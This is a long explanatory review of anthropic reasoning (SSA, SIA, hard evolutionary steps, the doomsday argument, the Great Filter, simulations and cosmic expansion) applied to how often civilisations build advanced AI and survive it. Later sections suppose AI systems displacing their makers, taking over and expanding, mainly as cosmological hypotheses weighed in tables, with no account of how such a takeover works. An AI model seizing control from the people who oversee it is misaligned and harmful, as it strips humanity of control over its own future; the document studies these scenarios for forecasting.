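Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence isn't hard to evolve, while SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. Their conclusion is about whether engineers can build AI. SSA gives less support to the idea that many planets reach our stage, because the origin of life could be nearly impossible. That would leave almost every planet lifeless without making AI any harder for engineers to build.

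### How improbable might the steps be?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, try to estimate the average wait for each evolutionary step. They fix the number of steps and, for each wait, start with credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude from about five minutes (roughly how fast bacteria can double) to 10^19 years. They then update on the fossil dates, taking into account that we could only observe a planet where every step happened in time.

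One version has four steps: life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. The credence that the waits for these steps are short enough to give a planet more than a 1% chance of completing all four falls from 18% before the update to 0.03% after it. The credence that a planet's chance is below 10^-24 rises from 29% to 89%. If the chance is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe, which has something like 10^24 stars.

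These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates count against very short waits, since a step that took a billion years probably didn't have an average wait of a million years. But they fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of 10^19 years, so the upper limit assumed for the waits largely determines how rare intelligence is estimated to be. If no wait could average more than about 16 billion years, the four-step version would put 10% credence on the chance of success being above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable. They compare the origin of life to a protein folding by blind search, which would have to try some 10^285 arrangements. The comparison is a fair reason to take enormous waits seriously, but it doesn't show that any real step resembled such a search, so the 89% mostly reflects how little anyone knows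 about these steps.

Some discoveries would greatly change the result. A second, independent origin of life would rule out extremely long waits for that step, just as the more than 40 separate origins of multicellular life do for multicellularity in general. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would have a similar effect. Older fossils of eukaryotes would help much less, since even a date of 3 billion years ago would allow average waits of over a trillion years. Adopting SIA would also reverse the conclusion, without any new discoveries, because it weights each set of waits by the chance that it produces observers.

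A red dwarf can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. In the model, the chance of success grows as T^n, so with two hard steps, an otherwise equally habitable planet there would be 40,000 times as likely to succeed as Earth. Because we orbit the Sun instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes red dwarf planets much less suitable for complex life. Astronomers may be able to test this prediction.

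### Were the steps hard at all?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. One of the two assumptions they challenge is that a step which seems to have happened only once must have been improbable.

An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the evidence of the other cases lost. The ancestors of plants acquired their chloroplasts by absorbing cyanobacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long considered this a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar only about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost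 certainly not know about it.

Another possibility is that the first success prevented later ones. Early cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any rival that was starting to produce oxygen. Life may have destroyed the conditions in which it began, by filling the air with oxygen.

The second assumption is that Earth was suitable all along. Carter wrote that if the steps were easy, it was hard to think of a reason for our arrival to be greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of one. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere reached that reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Fire needs about 88% of today's level. On this view, each step happened reasonably soon after the environment allowed it, so slow environmental change determined the timing.

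If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1 billion years, we arrived only 29% of the way through it. With one hard step inside that window, the chance of arriving this early is 29%, and with three it is about 2%. Our late arrival on Earth would then be no evidence for hard steps, although some could still have occurred before the window opened.

Carter had anticipated the point about oxygen, arguing that its rise was itself a result of evolution, perhaps of the origin of sex, which led to more varied life and so to more buried carbon. If that step was hard, counting the window from the arrival of oxygen leaves it out. Mills and colleagues answer that once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. They accept that if such an atmosphere was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would survive,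 with geological steps in place of biological ones.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose, and intelligence couldn't evolve until land vertebrates had. Short waits became more credible, but over 60% of the credence still went to chances below one in a trillion. Much of that 60% comes from the same very broad starting assumptions, so the result doesn't refute Mills and colleagues.

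Mills and colleagues show that neither uniqueness nor timing is enough to establish the hard-steps model, though they don't claim to have falsified it. The apparently even spacing of the steps is also weak evidence for the model. Their five candidate steps come about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average, and points placed at random on a line are rarely spaced so evenly. With five random points on a 5.5-billion-year line, the shortest of the six pieces would average about 0.15 billion years and the longest about 2.2 billion.

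We may learn more from telescopes. If the origin of life was hard, few Earth-like planets should have gases produced by life in their atmospheres. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was the hard step, signs of simple life may be common but oxygen-rich atmospheres rare. Finding oxygen produced by life on many such planets would be evidence against both hypotheses.

### Does the early origin of life help?

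Life seems to have appeared on Earth within about 500 million years, which looks like evidence that it starts easily. A well-known analysis from 2002 found strong evidence for this, but Brendon Brewer showed in 2008 that much of the strength came from the prior. Brewer and colleagues now compare three ways of calculating how well different rates fit the date. If λ is the rate at which life arises, a the date of its origin and t the latest date by which it had to begin, the first two both have the form

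**λ e^(−λa) / (1 − e^(−λt))**

In Brewer's 2008 version, t is today, about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, because we couldn't have observed a later origin. In a simplified version of the astronomer David Kipping's 2020 model, t is the end of the habitable window. Brewer and colleagues show that the two are compatible. Brewer's version treats today's date as background information, while the Kipping version also treats it as evidence. FIC multiplies the Kipping version by the chance that life arises on at least one of N planets, 1 − e^(−NλT). FNC uses only the Kipping version's numerator.

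The table gives the fit of each average wait relative to a wait of 500 million years, for a 5.5-billion-year window and a million habitable planets.

| Average wait for life | Brewer 2008 | Kipping, simplified | FIC | FNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 500 million years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 billion years | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion years | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
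| 1 billion billion years | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

Under the first two methods, the early date favours easy life over almost impossible life by only 3 or 4 to 1. FIC gives the same result unless life is so rare that a million planets would probably all be empty. With more planets, life would have to be even rarer before the result changed. Only FNC, which behaves like SIA here, strongly favours easy life, and mostly because of the number of observers rather than the date.

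Odds of 3 or 4 to 1 may still be too generous. These formulas treat life as the only uncertain step, but if other hard steps had to follow, life on a successful planet had to start early enough to leave time for them. With five hard steps in a 5.5-billion-year window, life starts within the first 500 million years on 38% of successful planets, however improbable its origin is, compared with 9% if life were the only hard step. So the more hard steps came later, the less we can infer from an early start about how easily life begins.

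### What the machines of 2026 can and can't show

The share of planets that reach advanced AI is a product of two factors:

**share that reach our stage × share of those that go on to build advanced AI**

Moravec and Chalmers used evolution as evidence about the second factor. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, there was little direct evidence to replace it, but there is now much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading tests of AI often stop being useful within two years of release because systems score so well on them. Forecasts of AI that matches people at most valuable work have moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues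 warn that all these methods have serious limitations. Still, existing AI systems are now better evidence than evolution about whether engineers can build advanced AI.

These machines provide almost no evidence about the first factor. Their designers started with computers, mathematics and an enormous supply of human writing, all of which came after every step that might have been hard for evolution. Quick success at this point might be slight evidence that brains were easier to evolve than we thought, but not about how often chemistry produces life or bacteria give rise to complex cells. Shulman makes the related point that nuclear fission and supersonic flight have been much easier for people than for evolution.

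The first factor is also far more uncertain than the second. If better machines raise the second from 50% to 90%, the product less than doubles, but estimates of the first still differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, depending on the treatment of hard steps and the choice between SSA and SIA.

### One route to AI

Our history may also be evidence about *how* civilisations approach advanced AI. As an unpublished illustration, let f be the share of all observers at our stage whose civilisations take the same route as ours, for example training large networks on the writing of their own species.

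Suppose we start with no idea what f is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally credible and the average is 1/2. We then treat our own position as one random draw from all observers at our stage. The probability of drawing our route is f, so the updated density is proportional to f. Scaled to a total of 1, it is 2f, and the new average is

**∫ f × 2f df = 2/3, with f running from 0 to 1**

One observation therefore raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3. Brewer and colleagues use the same calculation for someone who knows only that she was born in Wales and wonders how its population compares with that of the United States.

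The 2/3 result depends on treating all other routes as a single alternative. If there are ten possible routes and we start with a uniform prior over all ways of dividing the observers among them, observing our own route raises its expected share from 1/10 to only 2/11, or about 18%. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the possibilities into routes, so 2/3 illustrates how far one observation can move an even starting point and is not an estimate of our route's actual share.

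It is also a share of observers, which may differ from the share of civilisations. As Brewer and colleagues point out for life around different kinds of star, a randomly chosen observer is more likely to come from a civilisation with more people. Suppose civilisations on slow routes spend 300 years at our stage and those on fast routes spend 100, with equal populations and birth rates. If half of all civilisations are slow, 75% of the people who ever live at our stage belong to slow ones. If instead 2/3 of those people belong to slow civilisations, only 40% of civilisations are slow.

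This bias disappears if we know how long our civilisation has been at this stage. In year 50, the slow and fast civilisations in the example have the same number of people, so someone who knows the year should have a credence of 1/2 in being in each kind. After year 100, only the slow ones are left.

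## Does living before advanced AI suggest that few civilisations get past it?

Our position in time may be evidence about what happens to civilisations after they reach our stage. A civilisation that gets past advanced AI could go on to have far more people, or conscious machines, than had ever lived before. If many civilisations did this, an observer picked at random would almost certainly live after advanced AI. We live before it, so someone who accepts SSA can infer that few civilisations get past this stage. SIA cancels that inference but supports another pessimistic argument.

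### Our place in the order of births

The doomsday argument needs only one civilisation. Suppose N humans will ever live, and your birth rank k is your place in the order of their births. Someone drawn at random from all N is equally likely to have any of the N ranks, so

**probability of your rank = 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise**

Brewer and colleagues put the birth rank of people alive today at about 50 billion, though the figure depends on which early humans are counted. That rank is 1,000 times as probable if 100 billion humans will ever live as if 100 trillion will. If those are the only two possibilities, someone who starts with 1% credence in the smaller total ends with 91%.

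The result is milder if she considers a wide range of totals. If she starts with her credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance that the total is more than x times her own rank is 1/x. That leaves a 10% chance of more than 500 billion humans, a total that humanity would reach in about 3,500 years at the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year. There is a 21% chance that fewer than 13 billion births, about a century's worth, are still to come.

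FIC leads to the same 1/N. Brewer and colleagues include the birth rank, k, in the description of their reasoner, Alice. If at least k humans ever live, exactly one has that rank, and that person has a tiny chance ε of matching the rest of the description. Alice is therefore equally likely to exist for every total from k upwards. If she exists, the chance that she is the human selected is 1/N, so the combined probability is ε/N. If her description left out the rank, a larger total would make her existence more likely, because any of the N people could be Alice, but learning her rank would then bring in another factor of 1/N and cancel the gain. FNC has no selection step, so it rules out totals below k and gives all the others the same likelihood.

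The doomsday argument concerns the number of births, so a small population that lasts for millions of years fits it as well as early extinction does. The result also depends on the reference class. Brewer and colleagues point out that the class could be *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo* or all mammals, and that a wider class gives Alice a higher rank and a more optimistic forecast for that class. If the class contains only humans and advanced AI replaces them, N stops growing even if the machines continue for a billion years.

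SIA removes the argument, as it did in the gamma-ray burst example. It weights each population by its size, N, which cancels the 1/N, so the rank is not evidence for one total over another.

### Why don't we live in a vast civilisation?

Olum (2003), in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, applies SSA to the civilisations that exist now, so he doesn't need to count future people. He argues that inflation produces an infinite universe, which must contain civilisations billions of years older than ours, and that some of these will have filled their galaxies. Our galaxy has about 10^11 stars. If about 1% of them have a planet worth settling and each planet holds as many people as Earth, a civilisation that fills a galaxy has about 10^19 members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if only 10% of existing civilisations are this large, which Olum considers a conservative assumption,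 only about one observer in 100 million lives in a small civilisation.

Some civilisations might be larger still. A civilisation that spread as far as possible could fill ten million large galaxies, and if it used most of its stars' light, instead of the billionth that falls on a planet like Earth, it could support a billion times as many people around each star. Olum concludes that at most one observer in a billion belongs to a civilisation like ours.

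More generally, if a share g of civilisations is large and each large one has R times as many people as a small one, the share of observers in small civilisations is

**(1 − g) / (1 − g + gR)**

With R at a billion, this gives:

| Share of civilisations that are large | Share of observers in small civilisations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 110 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 50% |
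| 1 in a trillion | 99.9% |

Suppose someone is almost sure that the first row is right and gives the last row a credence of only one in a million. Under SSA, finding herself in a small civilisation raises that credence to 99%.

Olum finds it hard to imagine that only one civilisation in a billion grows, and he takes this result as a sign that either our picture of civilisations or the reasoning is mistaken. His best suggestion is that several obstacles combine. Perhaps a tenth of civilisations survive nuclear war, a tenth of those survive nanotechnology, a tenth of those still consist of separate individuals, and a tenth of those choose to colonise. Nine such steps would give one in a billion, though he calls this "somewhat of a stretch".

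We could instead treat our civilisation as a random one, which would make its small size unsurprising. Olum replies with an experiment in which thousands of volunteers join groups of either 10 or 1,000, with equally many groups of each size. A volunteer should be 99% confident of landing in a large group, and discussing the question with her group doesn't change that.

One objection is that members of vast civilisations may no longer wonder about any of this, so we should compare ourselves only with those who do. Olum replies with the example of the Higgs particle, which physicists hadn't yet found when he wrote. They had ruled out a low mass for it because their accelerators would probably have already produced a particle that light. But some unlucky civilisations would miss it even if its mass were low. If we compared ourselves only with civilisations still looking for the particle, our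 failure to find it could never count against a low mass.

In *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, Pimbblet replies to Olum that we are typical of the observers we know to exist, so the fault probably lies in the theory that predicts vast civilisations. But our being typical of known observers is compatible with any theory about the others. Restricting the class to known observers therefore removes both Olum's puzzle and his evidence against vast civilisations.

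SIA gives a better reply. Suppose small civilisations are equally common in two universes, but 10% of civilisations are large in the first and almost none are in the second. Someone who uses SIA and doesn't yet know the size of her own civilisation favours the first universe by about 100 million to one, because it has so many more people. Learning that her civilisation is small brings the odds back to even. Olum had argued the year before that observers who might have existed belong in the reference class, but he leaves them out here because the puzzle arises without them.

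### Do AI systems count as observers?

Olum considers the possibility that advanced civilisations consist of a single mind, or of minds too different from ours to belong in our reference class. He objects that some civilisations might settle their galaxies without changing their members much, and that the puzzle would remain even if only one in a billion did so.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, includes AI systems in the class and gives them extra weight. He starts with animals, which vastly outnumber humans, so if mice and fish are conscious, a randomly chosen conscious being on Earth is almost never human. Bostrom had already suggested sampling moments of experience instead of whole observers, so that a long life counts for more than a short one. Pereira also weights each moment by the size of the mind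 that has it. For example, if there were 1,000 mice for every human but a human mind were 10,000 times the size of a mouse's, humans would have 91% of the weight.

He then considers AI that surpasses the cleverest human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. If anyone builds one such system, he argues, many will probably follow, and their enormous minds will make up most of the conscious experience that ever exists. But he thinks we should expect our own minds to be fairly typical of that experience. He concludes that we will probably never build such AI, and that few civilisations like ours across the universe will. He adds that this makes even human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely that the road is over 10 miles long.

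The effect can be very large. Suppose someone is 90% confident that superintelligent minds will have 1,000 times the weight of all minds like ours, and 10% confident that there will never be any. Pereira's rule reduces the 90% to 0.9%, just as the promise to build space colonies reduced the chance of a gamma-ray burst.

Nobody has measured the sizes of minds, though Pereira hopes that something like phi, a proposed measure of consciousness, might measure them. He weights minds by size because humans would otherwise be untypical, and then uses our typicality to predict the future of AI. Someone could also exclude mice from the reference class, and could exclude superintelligent machines too.

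AI systems might also not be conscious. Pereira discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle concludes that a computer that follows rules understands nothing either. Pereira replies that brains understand things even though single neurons don't, and that engineers could in any case build a conscious machine that works like a brain. Brewer and colleagues deny that membership in the reference class has to depend on consciousness. They define a reference class as the set of things that one example can represent, and say someone could reason in the same way from one rock to other rocks.

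The choice strongly affects what SSA implies about control. Suppose we give equal credence to three hypotheses about what happens to every civilisation at our stage. Suppose also that whoever survives goes on to be 999 times as numerous as the people up to that point.

| What happens to every civilisation | Credence if AI systems count | Credence if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps control and grows | 0.1% | 0.05% |
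| AI displaces it and grows | 0.1% | 49.98% |
| It dies out and nothing replaces it | 99.8% | 49.98% |

If AI systems count as observers, our living this early is equally strong evidence against success and against a takeover by AI. If they don't, it gives no evidence against a takeover. It is evidence against success in both cases only because the example assumes that successful civilisations become enormous. A civilisation that keeps control and stays small would fit our position as well as extinction does.

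### A filter ahead of us

Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever stops almost every star from producing a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. As far as anyone can tell, none of the more than 10^20 stars that astronomers can see has produced one. The filter may consist of steps we have already passed, such as the origin of life, or of obstacles ahead of us.

Katja Grace argues in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that SIA makes a filter ahead of us much more likely. She compares three possible worlds that differ in where the filter lies. The numbers here are illustrative. Each world has a million planets, and each planet must pass three steps: life, intelligence and expansion. The filter lets through one candidate in 10,000, and each of the other steps lets through one in ten.

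| Where the filter is | Planets with life | Civilisations at our stage | Expanding civilisations | Starting credence | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.1% |
| Between life and our stage | 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.1% |
| After our stage | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1/3 | 99.8% |

All three worlds look equally empty from a distance, but the world with the late filter contains 1,000 times as many civilisations at our stage as either of the others. A civilisation at our stage has a one-in-ten chance of expanding in the first two worlds and a one-in-10,000 chance in the late-filter world. Our chance of expanding averages 6.7% on the starting credences, but falls to 0.03% under SIA.

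SIA cancels the doomsday argument but supports the filter argument, and Grace's follow-up post, *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, explains why. The doomsday argument compares worlds that each contain one person with your birth rank but have different numbers of later people. SSA favours the worlds with fewer later people, and SIA exactly offsets this. In the filter argument, the worlds also differ in how many people are in your position. SSA, with later people in the reference class, favours the worlds with more people in your position, and SIA favours them even more.

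Suppose the one expanding civilisation in the table has a million times as many people as a civilisation at our stage. If the reference class includes all these people, SSA favours the late filter over either of the others by about 990 to 1. If the class includes only observers at our stage, SSA leaves the odds even, and so does FIC. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) quotes the abstract of Grace's thesis on the subject, which reaches a similar result. She tested three rules and found that two reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters.

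*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised the objection, later withdrawn, that SIA should count only observers who are indistinguishable from us, which includes living on a planet called Earth. Every world has one Earth, so a late filter would seem to add no such observers. But the three worlds differ in how likely Earth was to produce anyone. In the table, a planet has a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching our stage if the filter comes early, and a one-in-100 chance if it comes late. The factor of 1,000 therefore appears even if we consider only Earth. This is the hermit's reasoning again, and it makes Grace's argument harder to dismiss than the presumptuous philosopher's, because her worlds differ in how common civilisations are and not in size.

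Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, show how strong the effect can be when we know much less. Suppose a star has a one-in-ten-billion chance of producing an expanding civilisation, and we have no idea how that chance divides between the steps before our stage and the steps after it. If we start with credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude, SIA makes us 90% confident that more than a tenth of all stars produce a civilisation at our stage, which would mean that fewer than one in a billion of those civilisations expand.

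### How much depends on the empty sky?

The result in the three-world example depends on every world having exactly one expanding civilisation. SIA favours worlds where many planets reach our stage, but that alone is no reason to think that few civilisations get further. Suppose there are either 10 or 10,000 civilisations at our stage, each with either a 10% or a 0.01% chance of expanding, and the four combinations start with equal credence. SIA then strongly favours 10,000 civilisations, but each of the two possible chances of expanding keeps 50% credence.

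We have reason to expect a late filter only when we add the observation that we see no expanding civilisations. If the expected number of visible ones is m, and each expands independently, the chance of seeing none is e^−m.

| Civilisations at our stage | Chance that each expands | Expected number expanding | Chance of an empty sky | Credence from the empty sky alone | With SIA as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
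| 10 | 10% | 1 | 37% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 58% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 37% | 21% | 99.6% |

Grace's argument needs evidence that there are few expanding civilisations, but it doesn't need their number to be fixed. Without SIA, the empty sky lowers the credence that a civilisation has a 10% chance of expanding from 50% to 21%. With SIA, it falls to 0.1%.

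*SIA won't doom you*, whose author had at first accepted Grace's argument, objects that the argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and how many civilisations we should expect to see depends on how long they have had to spread. Suppose only one expanding civilisation in 1,000 had enough of a head start for us to see it by now. The third row would then predict one visible civilisation instead of 1,000, and the credence in a 10% chance of expanding would rise from 0.1% to 27%. The objection therefore greatly weakens the argument if most civilisations are about as old as ours. But Olum points out that many stars formed billions of years before the Sun, which suggests that many civilisations could be older.

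An empty sky also doesn't show that civilisations die. A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* starts with 70% credence that intelligence is rare, 20% that it is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible and 5% that it is common but destroys itself. Seeing nothing rules out "common and visible" and raises each of the 5% figures to 6.25%. SIA then removes "rare", leaving invisibility and self-destruction at 50% each. The late filter may therefore be that civilisations stay at home or hide.

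The commenter also thinks that, without SIA, the empty sky is only weak evidence of doom. In their view, the steps before our stage could easily account for the whole filter, whereas war or disease would have to destroy nearly every civilisation to do the same, however much their biology and history differed. Hanson's *Beware future filters* (2010) nevertheless takes Grace's result seriously. Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, but then found that it implied doom in another way. If the whole filter is a factor of 10^20 and even a tenth of it, measured in orders of magnitude, lies ahead, a civilisation like ours has less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonisation. Hanson still thought that almost all of the filter most likely lay in the past, but he became far more eager to build refuges.

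### Can AI be the late filter?

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI might be the filter. On his account, civilisations build superintelligent AI before they settle securely on other planets, and their technological phase typically lasts less than 200 years. Very few technological civilisations would then exist at any one time, which would explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing.

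Hanson reports an objection that Grace raised to this idea in 2010. An AI powerful enough to displace its makers could also spread through space, where it would leave visible marks. If such takeovers were common, we should see the results. A takeover therefore ends the original civilisation but doesn't explain the empty sky. Hanson says the same of descendants whose values drift far from ours, and of fast-spreading swarms of self-copying machines. He thinks a late filter could still include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a totalitarian government that ends growth.

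If anything, AI makes the absence of visible alien civilisations harder to explain. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out that machines could colonise space more easily than living things can, so someone who thinks civilisations regularly build advanced AI must also explain why we don't see the machines.

AI can be the filter only if it destroys civilisations and then almost never expands. In the late-filter world, 10,000 civilisations reach our stage and one expands. If half of them lose control to AI, at most one of those 5,000 AI systems can have expanded. AI could be the filter if civilisations usually destroyed themselves with AI weapons that couldn't continue without them, or if AI systems nearly always broke down or chose not to expand. Garrett's proposal needs something like this to hold across thousands of independent cases, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is dangerous.

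We also learn little from a late filter about whether civilisations are more likely to keep control of advanced AI or lose control to an AI that expands. Either outcome would be visible, so the empty sky is evidence against both. If nuclear war stops nearly every civilisation before it can build advanced AI, both outcomes become rare, but the ratio between them may stay the same.

### Observers who only seem to live before advanced AI

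Everything so far assumes that observers with our history really do live before advanced AI. Bostrom questioned this in a 2003 paper. A civilisation with enough computing power might simulate people like its own ancestors in such detail that they were conscious and took their world to be real. Let f be the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to reach this level of technology, and let N now be the average number of histories like ours that each of them simulates. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, there are fN simulated people for every real one. The simulated share is then

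**fN / (fN + 1)**

If 1% of civilisations get that far and each runs 1,000 simulations on average, fN is 10, so 10/11, or 91%, of people with histories like ours are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations reach that level, those that do run almost no such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. He doesn't claim to know which. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the chance that we are simulated at around 20%.

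Xu and Shulman use this argument against the late filter. Simulated people with our experiences could be us, so they count as much under SIA as real people do. The next table adds simulations to Grace's worlds, each with one expanding civilisation, and counts real and simulated histories together.

| Simulations run by the expanding civilisation | Histories like ours, early filter | Histories like ours, late filter | SIA favours the late filter by |
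|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 20,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 1,010,000 | 1.01 to 1 |

With a million simulations, the real civilisations hardly affect the total, so the filter's location makes almost no difference to SIA. SIA also favours the hypothesis that such simulations exist. Xu and Shulman suppose that, per galaxy, an expanding civilisation would produce a trillion times as many simulated observers like us as there would be real ones if civilisations were common but never expanded. SIA then favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one, which would outweigh most people's doubts about whether simulated people are possible or conscious. The number of simulations is greatest when some civilisation colonises nearly everything within reach, so SIA disfavours a filter that stops *every* civilisation.

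Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA. They argue that someone who accepts its enormous factors in Grace's argument can't consistently ignore them here. That seems right, though it may be a better reason to doubt SIA than to believe that we are simulated.

Pereira offers a reason to expect fewer simulated minds. Running a simulation doesn't increase the number of operations a computer can perform, so simulated worlds must be simpler or slower than the world that contains them. He admits that a simulation could devote most of its power to minds and little to their surroundings, but he thinks this would give them an impoverished world unlike ours. A simulation might avoid this by supplying only the details that someone was looking at.

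*Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion. Its arguments against that conclusion don't require treating all the possibilities as equally likely. Bostrom's fraction equals our chance of being simulated only if we treat ourselves as equally likely to be any real or simulated person. If computers can't be conscious, we shouldn't count simulated people, and Grace's argument regains its full strength. Pereira's argument would then fail for AI that runs on ordinary computers.

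The simulation argument also gives us little reason for optimism about our own future. If we assume we are not simulated, we must be in one of the real civilisations, and SIA again favours the late filter by 1,000 to 1. If we are simulated, whoever runs the simulation may never let us expand, because simulating one planet takes much less computation than simulating a civilisation spread across a galaxy.

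## What does an empty sky say about civilisations that expand?

Grace used the empty sky as evidence that few civilisations expand. But expansion may also determine which observers are there to see it. If expanding civilisations, or the machines that replaced them, spread from galaxy to galaxy and prevent new civilisations from arising wherever they go, observers at our stage can exist only in places they have not reached.

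This affects the number of observers like us in two opposite ways. If civilisations arise often, more planets could reach our stage, but less of the universe stays empty long enough for that to happen. Several researchers have used this trade-off to estimate how many civilisations expand, and they disagree mainly because they use different anthropic rules.

### How few launches would fill the universe?

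Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that self-copying probes could cross the Milky Way many times within its present age. Our existence therefore suggests that nobody in this galaxy ever launched aggressive probes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to the whole universe, using a model with three inputs: the rate r of launches per galaxy, the speed of expansion, and the earliest possible launch date.

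Consider one galaxy today. It is still empty only if it has launched nothing itself and no expansion from elsewhere has arrived. For each moment in the past, Kipping works out how far an expansion starting then would have travelled by now, allowing for the growth of space. That distance gives a sphere around our chosen galaxy, and any launch inside the sphere at that moment would have reached it. Adding up the launches expected in all these spheres gives the number that should have arrived by now. This number is proportional to r, so we can write it as kr. If launches are independent, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−kr), and so

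**share of galaxies filled by now = 1 − e^(−kr)**

The constant k grows almost exactly with the cube of the speed, because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius.

Half the galaxies are filled when kr is 0.69. If expansions travel at a tenth of the speed of light and can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, this happens when only one galaxy in a million has launched an expansion. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. These fractions are small because an early expansion has had billions of years to spread. At the slower speed, about 700,000 galaxies are close enough to have reached ours, averaged over possible launch dates.

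The starting date matters much less than the speed. Kipping's starting date of 4.5 billion years is the time Earth took to produce us, and allows no time for the first planets to form. A more cautious date of 7.3 billion years adds the age of the universe when the oldest known small rocky planets formed. With that date, filling half of space at the slower speed requires one launch per 240,000 galaxies.

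The change from empty to full is also abrupt. A launch rate a tenth of the half-filling rate leaves 93% of galaxies empty, and a rate ten times the half-filling rate leaves 0.1% empty. Kipping says the rate has to be very low for us to exist. He calls this a fine-tuning problem and compares it to the unexplained smallness of the energy of empty space. The comparison seems strained, as he partly concedes. A launch rate is a product of many chances, such as the chance that life starts and the chance that it becomes intelligent, and if any of them is extremely small, the rate will be low without fine-tuning. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave most of their credence to values below 10^-24 for the chance that a planet produces intelligence.

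### SIA and the half-full universe

Under SSA, our existence is again no evidence if the reference class is observers at our stage, because every member of that class lives in an empty region. Kipping points out that even a universe that is 99.9% filled has gaps, and that an infinite one has infinitely many.

Under SIA, the number of observers in the gaps matters. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to r. They survive to our stage only in the share of galaxies that is still empty, so

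**SIA weight = r × e^(−kr)**

Doubling r nearly doubles the weight when r is small, but reduces it when r is large, because the exponential then shrinks by a larger factor than r grows. The slope of the curve is (1 − kr) × e^(−kr), so the weight peaks when kr is 1. At that point the share of galaxies filled is 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

| Expected arrivals at our galaxy by now (kr) | Share of galaxies filled | SIA weight, relative to the peak |
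|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 82% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

The weighting peaks at 63%, but that isn't a forecast, because what someone should believe also depends on her credences before she applies the weight. If she spreads those credences evenly over orders of magnitude of r, she should end up finding every filled share between 0% and 100% equally credible, with an average of 50%.

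Kipping also considers counting moments of experience over all of time instead of observers alive today. In his model, quadrupling the launch rate only halves the time until the universe is half full, so a fast-filling universe still produces more observers before it fills. Counting this way would favour high launch rates and imply that the remaining gaps will soon fill. He presents this as a rough scaling argument, since the model leaves out the ageing of stars.

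### Do observers arise in proportion to launches?

Kipping justifies the first factor in the weight by saying that the chance of a technological species developing is "presumably" proportional to the launch rate. Olson had given a fuller argument in 2020. Every expanding civilisation must have passed through something like our stage, so the launch rate equals the rate at which civilisations reach our stage multiplied by q, the share of them that go on to expand. If our uncertainty about q is independent of our uncertainty about the launch rate, averaging over q leaves the number of observers proportional to the launch rate.

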